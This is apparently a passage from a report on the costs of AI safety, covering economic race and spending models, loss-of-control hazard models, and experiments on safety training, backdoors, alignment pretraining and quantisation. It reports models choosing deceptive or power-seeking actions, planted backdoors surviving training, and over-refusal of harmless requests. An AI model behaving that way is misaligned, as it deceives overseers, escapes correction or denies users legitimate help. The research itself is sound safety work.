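They also found that more information can increase the danger. If both teams in the example know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A leader with a big advantage can be careful and still stay ahead, but a leader with a rival just behind has to cut safety to keep its lead. Secrecy is still not a good policy in general, because it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

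These results assume that only the winner builds the AI, that no customer, insurer or court rewards a team for being careful, and that the teams cannot make a binding agreement. These assumptions fit a race to build one decisive technology better than the market for AI medical assistants, where several companies can sell products and a hospital can sue over a bad one. Some developers have also paused work for safety reasons, as the record of deployed systems later in the report shows.

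Another assumption is that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If better safety research halved that reduction, then with μ and e both at 1, the safety level at which the teams stop cutting would rise from 0.5 to 1, and neither would cut its safety at all. Such research could therefore end the race to cut corners without an agreement between the teams.

### What a country should spend

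A disaster could also hurt people who had no part in the race. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It takes the development of AI as given and considers only spending on its risks.

Jones begins with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is roughly the figure agencies use. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies this figure to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, so airbags are worth far more than they cost by this standard.

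At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. A country could spread that cost over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, spending 5–10% of income a year. But this would be the right amount only if the spending removed the whole risk.

Jones's model allows for spending that works less well. His main inputs are:

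- a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years;
- a limit on what money can do, so that even unlimited spending would remove only half of the risk;
- an effectiveness of 50%, meaning that one year's entire GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove;
- a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption, before an adjustment for the ten-year wait;
- no value for future generations.

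It is best to keep spending until another dollar would do as much good if people consumed it instead. With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, it falls to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model with many random combinations of inputs, and the best level averaged above 8%. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile.

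For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that this may not have been the right amount to give up.

Jones's answer depends heavily, and in a slightly odd way, on how effective the spending is. The following figures come from solving his equation with different values for effectiveness and his other main inputs unchanged.

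| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | About 0% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 50% (Jones's main case) | 15.8% |
| 90% | 10.5% |

Optimal spending on safety is highest when safety work is useful but expensive. If spending barely reduces risk, the money is better used elsewhere, and if it works very well, a smaller amount removes most of the removable risk. Jones had no measurement of how effective real spending is, so he tried values from 0% to 99%.

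The model supports spending more on AI safety if that spending is at least moderately effective. It cannot show which projects a government should fund. It also covers only extinction, so spending to make medical assistants more reliable would need a separate justification. *Platypus Economics* discloses that Jones has taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic since writing the paper.

### Who should give up the computing power

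Spending more does not always expand safety research immediately, because the work needs chips that developers already use for other things. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether those chips should be taken from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. A developer initially gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

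The danger comes both from using the current AI and from building a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers:

monthly hazard = (danger from current AI + danger from the next advance) × e^(−S)

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later time. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

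Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress in safety happens without it, for example as staff study the models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Quadrupling that share from 5% to 20% therefore makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

If the computing power for safety work comes from what serves customers, they get less service now, but stronger models arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, development slows. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before each advance, but people are exposed to each model's dangers for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research ends.

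Gan compares taking computing power for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, when safety already has about 15% of the total. Taking a little more from research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. However, if customers could use all the freed chips as soon as development ended, they would lose 68% more service from slower research than from giving up computing power directly, so customers would be the better source. If they could use none of those chips, they would lose 6% less service from slower research, and research would be the better source. The better source switches from research to customers when customers can use more than 63.5% of all computing power after development ends.

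For the main result, Gan assumes that customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. All the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, and developers use most of it early. Safety's share of total computing power starts at more than a third and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early safety work takes less from customers because models are weaker and chips scarcer, and it protects against everything that comes later.

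The plan cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. The total hazard falls by nearly half in both cases, so the two results reflect the same estimate of what safety research can do. A constant safety share of about 15%, with the same loss of service to customers, cuts the probability only from 75% to 58%. At this level of lost service, also letting developers slow capability research improves the best result by less than one percentage point, but the gain can be much larger if customers give up more service.

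The size of these results depends on forecasters' judgements. The AI Futures Project, which wants to postpone superintelligence, supplied the 75% probability in a worked example and judged that requiring safety cases could reduce it to 40%. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. To produce it, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a figure inferred from the forecast rather than observed.

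The advice about which activity should give up computing power is also sensitive to the model's inputs. If capability research already uses more than 64% of the computing power, Gan finds that the extra amount should come from research even if customers could use every freed chip. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That points towards slowing capability research, but the 73% also includes free users and internal work, so research's share could be below 64%. A different assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers can also reverse the answer.

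Like the hospital's accounts, the model omits important things. It includes only one developer, represents rivals only as a limit on how long that developer can delay, and assumes that the developer follows the plan. It therefore shows what the developer could achieve by cooperating. The race model helps explain why the developer might refuse to cooperate.

### The unknown productivity of safety research

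Each model needs a figure for how much a given effort improves safety. The hospital can measure its own figure, for example by slipping known errors into the nurses' work and counting how many they catch. Nobody can run a similar test for the loss of control over future AI. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, Jones tried a range of values, and Gan worked backwards from a forecast.

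Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows how much advice can change when this figure changes. In the paper, a regulator promises that the combined hazard from three leading developers will never exceed about 5% a month, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline is based on a forecast that a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

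Without any safety knowledge, the danger from using the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan worked out, each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety, or at least 17.2 months for all of them. Developers have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's figure, even using every chip for all 30 months would not bring the danger down to the ceiling.

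In practice, developers also need chips to build the stronger models. Gan's solution is to spend up to a year on safety research alone, then follow the original development schedule. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, developers can later keep to that schedule with a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (Gan's figure = 1) | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? | Service lost by customers over five years |
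|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | No plan works |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes, after 12 months of safety research alone | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, after 7.5 months of safety research alone | 4.1% |

Both workable plans leave about an 8% chance of catastrophe at the productivity Gan designed them for, but under the more expensive one, customers get nothing for the first 30 months. A regulator that could rule out the lower productivity would spare customers most of that loss.

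Slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research produced no useful knowledge. Gan tested a rule that gives safety 25% of computing power and leaves only 7.7% for capability research. When safety research is useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because people spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the first model is relatively safe and the extra chips that accumulate during the pause let developers move through the more dangerous stages faster. That benefit depends on the assumption that faster progress does not make each advance more dangerous.

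The productivity of safety research also affects who should give up computing power for it. In Gan's paper on computing power, if safety research is only a tenth as productive as assumed, the extra computing power should come from customers, even when they could not use the chips freed later. Slowing capability research instead would expose people more to dangerous models and yield little useful knowledge.

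Better evidence about productivity could therefore be very valuable, but researchers would have to gather it from today's models, and it might not apply to stronger ones. Gan tested a case in which half of the safety knowledge is no longer useful by the time the final model arrives. Doing safety research first then requires research productivity to be higher than Gan calculated from the forecast.

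## Training experiments: does safety training make models less capable?

OpenAI's InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that training GPT-3 on contractors' rankings had made it worse on some public language benchmarks. The team greatly reduced the decline by mixing in updates from pre-training text, so the model kept training on ordinary prediction while it learned the contractors' preferences. InstructGPT learned few refusals, so the decline came mostly from turning a text predictor into an assistant, and safety training might cause a larger or smaller one.

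Later results depended on model size. In the 2022 paper that reported "alignment bonuses", Bai and colleagues found that similar training made models below about 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) less capable but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. According to the review of this research in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the loss of capability behaves like forgetting, and that averaging a model's weights from before and after the training reduces it.

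### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, has 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made the model by training an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on worked solutions to hard problems.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning model with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They did this separately with two sets of responses. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other set, taken from a dataset called SafeChain, each response contains long reasoning about the request before the refusal. The team then tested each version on 1,000 new harmful questions, using another model to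 judge the answers, and on three reasoning tests: AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

| Percentages | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short fixed refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
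| Or longer reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had more than tripled the share of harmful answers, an example of fine-tuning weakening safety. Training on the short refusals almost eliminated those answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary assistant it came from. Training on the longer responses harmed reasoning less, but harmful answers were still nearly twice as common as in the ordinary assistant.

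The loss from the longer responses is less certain than it looks in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems, which accounts for nearly half of the fall in the average. A score of 40% on a test that short has a standard error of about nine points. Scores on the two longer tests also fell, by 7 and 4 points. The drop after the short refusals is far too large to be due to chance.

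The SafeChain paper had reported no such loss. According to Huang and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning on its data made models safer and raised some reasoning scores. Results for two more 32-billion-parameter models were mixed. One, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples, an idea that later became the basis for a remedy.

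Large developers don't train models this way. Huang and colleagues trained their model for five passes on harmful requests alone, so it practised only refusing. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that about 150,000 (7%) of the 2.15 million conversations in the published training mixture for Olmo 3, an open model, concern safety. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and harmless while continuing to train its reasoning. Huang and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning and say their findings may not apply to it.

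Safety training reduces capability much less when it uses a gentler method, LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. When Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used LoRA in *THINKSAFE* to train smaller models on the same two kinds of data, average reasoning scores fell by about 5 points at most, and some rose. The fall from 63.4% to 32.5% therefore shows how badly safety training can go, but is a poor estimate of the usual loss.

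### Keeping safety updates away from other abilities

Sun and colleagues attribute part of the alignment tax to forgetting, which builds up one training step at a time. At each step, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would rise if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A step that reduces the error on safety examples may increase the error on algebra, because both depend on many of the same weights.

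The parameters behind a model's safety behaviour only partly overlap with those behind its other abilities. Canale cites an experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters undid its safety training without much effect on its usefulness. This suggests that a developer could change safety behaviour without affecting most other abilities, if they knew which changes the training software should avoid.

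Sun and colleagues tested a method called orthogonal gradient projection, which works as follows:

1. Choose small sets of examples that represent the abilities to keep. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples in each were enough.
2. Calculate the gradient for each set. These gradients show which changes to the weights would affect those abilities. Convert them into directions at right angles to one another, so that no change counts twice.
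3. Calculate the gradient for the safety examples and subtract the part that lies along those directions.
4. Update the weights using what remains.
5. Recalculate the directions every few steps, because they shift as the weights change.

With a single direction u of length 1 and a safety gradient g, the third step is

new gradient = g − (g · u) u

where g · u measures how far the two overlap. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (5, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Subtracting 3u, or (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4). The overlap between this and u is 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0, so a very small step leaves the general ability unchanged. The safety error still falls, but only 64% as fast as it would have. A real model has billions of weights and loses only a couple of directions, so it has much more room to learn.

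The protection is approximate because real training steps are not infinitely small. It also covers only the abilities in the chosen examples. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, a helpfulness set alone did little to protect the model's factual accuracy, but a truthfulness set restored most of it. A developer of a medical assistant would presumably need to include medical examples.

The team tried the method on two small assistant models, using 10,000 safety examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on sample answers only, and Llama-3.1-8B on both sample answers and pairs of answers with the safer one marked.

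| Score (%) | Qwen before | Qwen, plain training | Qwen, projection | Llama before | Llama, plain training | Llama, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Safety (WildChat) | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
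| Robustness (AdvGLUE) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

Projection recovered most of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions and more than half of Llama's, but almost none of Qwen's lost robustness. Both models also lost some of the safety they had gained, and Llama lost a good deal of it on WildChat.

Older remedies did worse on Qwen. Averaging the weights from before and after training, as Lin and colleagues had suggested, gave 61.7% for following instructions but only 66.7% on StrongREJECT. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, which is similar to InstructGPT's remedy, gave 53.4% for following instructions and 70.4% on StrongREJECT, so the model was both less safe and less capable than after plain safety training. On Llama, averaging preserved more of the model's ability to follow instructions than projection did but led to more harmful answers, so the choice is harder.

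Sun and colleagues also summarise ten tests in one number, the average percentage change from the original model. When Qwen went through both stages of training, projection raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7%. Recalculating it from the separate scores shows that 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen scored 0.5% on SimpleQA without projection and 3.0% with it. Because the original model scored only 3.3%, this gain of 2.5 points counts as a 75% improvement. On Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire gain. Sun and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from the average alone, and their instruction-following scores are better evidence.

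Projection takes extra computation. Plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes, training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data took just over 4 hours. An extra hour of training is trivial for a model this small.

Two teams have applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) restrict safety updates to the null space of general tasks, meaning the weight changes that don't affect how the model handles those tasks. They report better safety than existing methods, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or following instructions. They needed only 40% of a public safety dataset and no large supply of general examples. They also prove that the method preserves the model's core abilities, although such a proof can only cover abilities that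 the chosen general tasks represent.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the overlap only when the safety update would make reasoning worse, and trains on reasoning problems at the same time. Its comparisons help fill the gap that Huang and colleagues left by including ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward for safe answers. That training lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five capability tests from 65.5% to 61.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 73.4% to 72.5%. Both losses are far smaller than the one from short fixed refusals.

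With their full method, the averages were 64.8% and 73.8%, and both models were much safer than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Sun, Liu and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is roughly true of the averages, but the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Projection also explains only part of the result. When the team left it out, the smaller model scored 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 points lower in mathematics.

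The version of the smaller model with these scores also refused 47.7% of harmless test requests, compared with 4.7% for the original. This increase was the largest drawback of the safety training, and the capability tests did not measure it. Adding harmless examples to the training cut the refusal rate to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe.

Sun, Liu and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 specialised chips. The share of responses whose written reasoning correctly handled the danger in a request rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. These results are the best sign that the approach can work on a large model, but a knowledge test may not detect the kind of damage to multi-step reasoning that Huang and colleagues found.

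### Changing the examples

A developer can also give the model better examples instead of changing how it learns. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up the suspicion about SafeChain. Safety examples usually come from another model or a person, so training pushes the target model towards an unfamiliar way of writing as well as towards refusal. The researchers proposed that the unfamiliar writing causes much of the loss in capability.

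Their remedy is to have the target model rewrite each example in its own words before it is trained on them. If a rewrite is too long or discusses the task instead of doing it, they use the original example. On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, training on the original short refusals cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples cut it to 48.7%. The average share of safe answers was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. The 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

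Rewriting recovered most of the loss, but 8 or 9 points of it remained, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. Rewriting also helped much less with STAR-1, another safety dataset, where it raised accuracy only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Xie and colleagues varied the amount of unfamiliar text in two experiments. In the first, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600. In the second, they kept the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share of the examples, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both trends fit their explanation. However, 600 original examples seem to have given 16.4% accuracy in the first experiment and 29.0% in the second, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

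They also found that training on only ten short refusals raised the model's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, perhaps because the model already had the relevant knowledge from earlier training. But it also learned to refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, all of which it had answered before. A small amount of safety training may preserve a model's reasoning and still make it much less useful.

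Lee and colleagues go further and have the model write its own examples from scratch. They tell it that a request is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect the reasoning and refusal it produces. A second model filters out unsafe responses. The first model then trains on the remaining responses with the instruction removed, so it learns to refuse without being told to. The training data also include its ordinary answers to harmless requests.

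On Qwen3-4B, this cut harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. The model refused 2.8% of harmless requests, up from 0.8%. Results were weaker on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which still gave harmful responses 40.4% of the time and lost 1 point of reasoning accuracy.

Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size on each other's examples. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points, which supports the idea that a model loses less capability when it learns safety from its own writing. The safety figures call for more caution, because the team used versions of the same program, Llama Guard, to filter the training data and to judge the harmful-request tests. If Llama Guard misses some kind of harm, the model could learn to produce it and still score well.

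The method also relies on the model already being able to recognise a harmful request. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an attempt to build in good behaviour earlier. A team led by the AI research group Geodesic Research trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as being deceptive or seeking power.

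The model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. On scenarios with no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%, so the model had learned something more general than the answers. Removing text about AI from the training data helped much less, lowering the rate only from 45% to 31%. After the first two models went through the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, their rates were still 9% and 34%.

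The documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Scores on simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning each fell by 11 points, while instruction-following scores stayed the same. Adding the documents only near the end of pre-training reduced the average drop to about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the team to repeat runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers also note that other developers had tuned the ordinary training text to do well on several of the same tests.

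These results are hard to compare with the others because choosing the better of two actions is a different skill from refusing a dangerous request, and a model could do one well and the other badly. Adding documents late is attractive in practice because a developer can try it on an existing model without paying for all of pre-training again.

### Does the cost grow with model size?

Bai and colleagues found that safety training damaged larger models less than smaller ones. If it damaged larger models more, the loss of capability would become more serious as developers built more powerful systems. Lee and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family suggest the same pattern, although they did not set out to test for it. The table shows how average reasoning accuracy changed after training on each kind of refusal.

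| Parameters | Before training | Short fixed refusals | Longer reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.0% | −4.3 points | −5.1 points |
| 1.7 billion | 64.9% | −0.9 | −3.9 |
| 4 billion | 74.5% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 8 billion | 76.1% | +1.9 | +2.6 |

In a second family, based on DeepSeek-R1, the largest of three models lost the most, up to 4.7 points. But that model started from a different base, so size may not be the reason. Xie and colleagues' models fit the Qwen3 pattern, in which larger models lose less. On the three reasoning tests given to both sizes, plain training on short refusals lowered scores by 47 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by a smaller but still very large 26 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

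Canale asks a related question, which is how much more safety work a larger model needs. For each risk, the burden B is the effort that a particular method takes to bring a model of size N down to a fixed rate of failure:

B = a × N^α

Here, a sets the starting level and the exponent α sets how fast the burden grows with model size. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much safety work, which a developer can afford if its budget grows in proportion to the model. The share of that budget spent on safety work shrinks if α is below 1 and grows if α is above 1.

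Canale preregistered two studies, fixing the method and the rules for interpreting the results in advance. The first reanalysed public data on Pythia models that classify text, and measured the computation needed to bring the share of attacks that succeed below 10%. The second trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct four problems.

| Problem | Exponent α | Effort for a model ten times larger | Does the burden grow more slowly than the model? |
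|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 4.0 times | Yes |
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times | Yes |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3.0 times | Yes |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 7.8 times | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | No usable estimate | Unknown | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, that makes a model misbehave. When Canale knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When the safety training did not include the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Knowing the trigger mattered more than the amount of effort, and an exponent doesn't capture this difference.

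Even the favourable results are less reassuring for large models. For false answers and risky dispositions, the burden grew faster with size among the largest models, and the exponent between neighbouring sizes approached 1. The result for false answers was also much weaker when Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error. Both results were replicated in a second family of models with up to 14 billion parameters, but the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model.

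Canale also proves that, when a total burden combines several risks with different exponents, measurements on small models underestimate how fast it will eventually grow. For example, if one risk needs 90 units of work and has an exponent of 0.5, and another needs 10 units and has an exponent of 1.2, a model ten times larger needs 4.4 times as much work in total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the work by 7.7, and the one after that by 12.5. A developer who stopped measuring after the first increase would conclude that safety work grows more slowly than model size, even though the second risk was about to account for most of the work.

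These exponents describe the effort needed to reach a safety target, and a model could need more effort without losing more capability. They also apply only to the risks, training methods and tests studied. Canale declines to say how the burden grows for current frontier models. The evidence supports that caution, because the second study used only one low-cost training method for each risk and tested models on questions with two possible answers.

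### Small models and short questions

Researchers use small open models because they can afford to train them repeatedly and can change their weights. Most of the models in these experiments have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A leading developer has more data, more staff and better ways to combine safety with other training, so its models could lose less capability. But it also has to prevent more kinds of harm, including misuse that small models are too weak to assist, which could make the loss larger.

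The capability tests mostly consist of short, self-contained questions with one correct answer. A model assisting a doctor may have to follow a long conversation, notice missing information and revise its advice. Damage to those abilities might not lower its score on a mathematics test. None of these experiments involved training a model on the professional rules that govern medicine or law, so they don't show how such training would affect its work.

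Small differences on these tests are also hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study which found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had largely stopped separating the best models from one another. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently. A harmful-answer rate of 5% in one experiment may therefore be more dangerous than a rate of 10% in another.

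Most of the safety scores depend on how a model responds to requests labelled harmful, and refusing is the easiest way to score well. The labels can be crude. One example of a harmful question from Huang and colleagues asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model worked out the answer, which counted against it. After SafeChain training, the model tried to answer but wrongly concluded that no such word existed. The version trained on short refusals declined, which counted as safe.

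Separate tests of over-refusal show that a drop in harmful responses can be misleading. When Lee and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on short refusals, its harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell from 66.5% to 11.8%, but it then refused 83.6% of harmless requests. Those requests are short and plainly harmless, so a model could answer all of them and still refuse to help a patient with ten days of alprazolam left.

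## Experiments on cheaper and specialised models

Organisations usually change a model further after its safety training. A clinic that cannot afford to run a large model may use a compressed copy, and a bank may train a general assistant further on its own documents. The people who make these changes often check only that the model still performs its intended task.

### Five ways to change a finished model

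| Method | What it does | How it can disturb safety |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Rounding errors can affect the weights behind refusals |
| Pruning | Sets the weights that seem least important to zero | Weights that matter little for ordinary text may matter for safety |
| Distillation | Trains a small model on a larger model's answers | The answers may teach a skill but include few refusals |
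| Context compression | Turns a long text into a short list of numbers for the model to read | The numbers may keep the meaning but lose whatever triggers a refusal |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of a particular job | Changes that help with the job can also affect safety |

Quantisation can shrink a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the model can run on a much cheaper machine. But a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and the software has to round every weight to one of them.

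Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and found that simple distillation meant to improve reasoning generally weakened safety. Training on worked solutions similarly weakened the safety of the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues later trained to refuse.

### An audit of quantised models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether an organisation can assume that a quantised model is still safe if it still writes good answers. The audit used six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. It covered GGUF, a format that people often use to run models on their own computers, at levels from 8 bits down to 2, and two 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. Including six baselines, the least compressed version of each model, it tested 51 combinations of model and format.

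Every version went through the same tests. The quality measures included BERTScore, which estimates how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. The safety tests covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, common falsehoods and stereotypes. Kadadekar called a version a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Nine versions met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it.

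| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
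| Mistral-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |

The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B had a BERTScore 8.5 points higher than the original's, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68.2 points lower. A buyer who looked only at quality would probably prefer the quantised version. The original must have refused at least 68.2% of the harmful requests, and the quantised version at most 31.8%. All the drops in refusal rate in the table are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the test had 220 harmful requests. If so, the quantised version refused 150 fewer of them than the original.

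The 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions include seven of the nine hidden dangers. Another two, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so a quality check would have caught them. Only the remaining two, apparently the versions of Qwen2.5-7B, passed the audit. The GGUF versions did much better. At 5 bits or more, their refusal rates never changed by more than 3 points when a judge model counted the refusals. However, one of the six 4-bit versions failed the audit.

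No quality score could reliably replace the safety tests. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and each pair moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. Examining the models' internal workings did not help much either. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this happened in harmless versions as well as dangerous ones.

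A score based on changes in the wording of refusals was more useful. It flagged all ten versions in the table and rated 23 of the 45 quantised versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the score on these versions, so it may work less well elsewhere. It can help a tester decide which versions to examine first, but a low-risk rating does not prove that a version is safe.

The largest drops in refusals are convincing, but the smaller ones are less certain because, with 220 requests, chance alone can move a refusal rate by several points. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. When the judge model counted them, the largest change among the GPTQ versions was 51 points, and no 3-bit GGUF version changed by more than 8.2 points. By that count, the 3-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B would not be a hidden danger.

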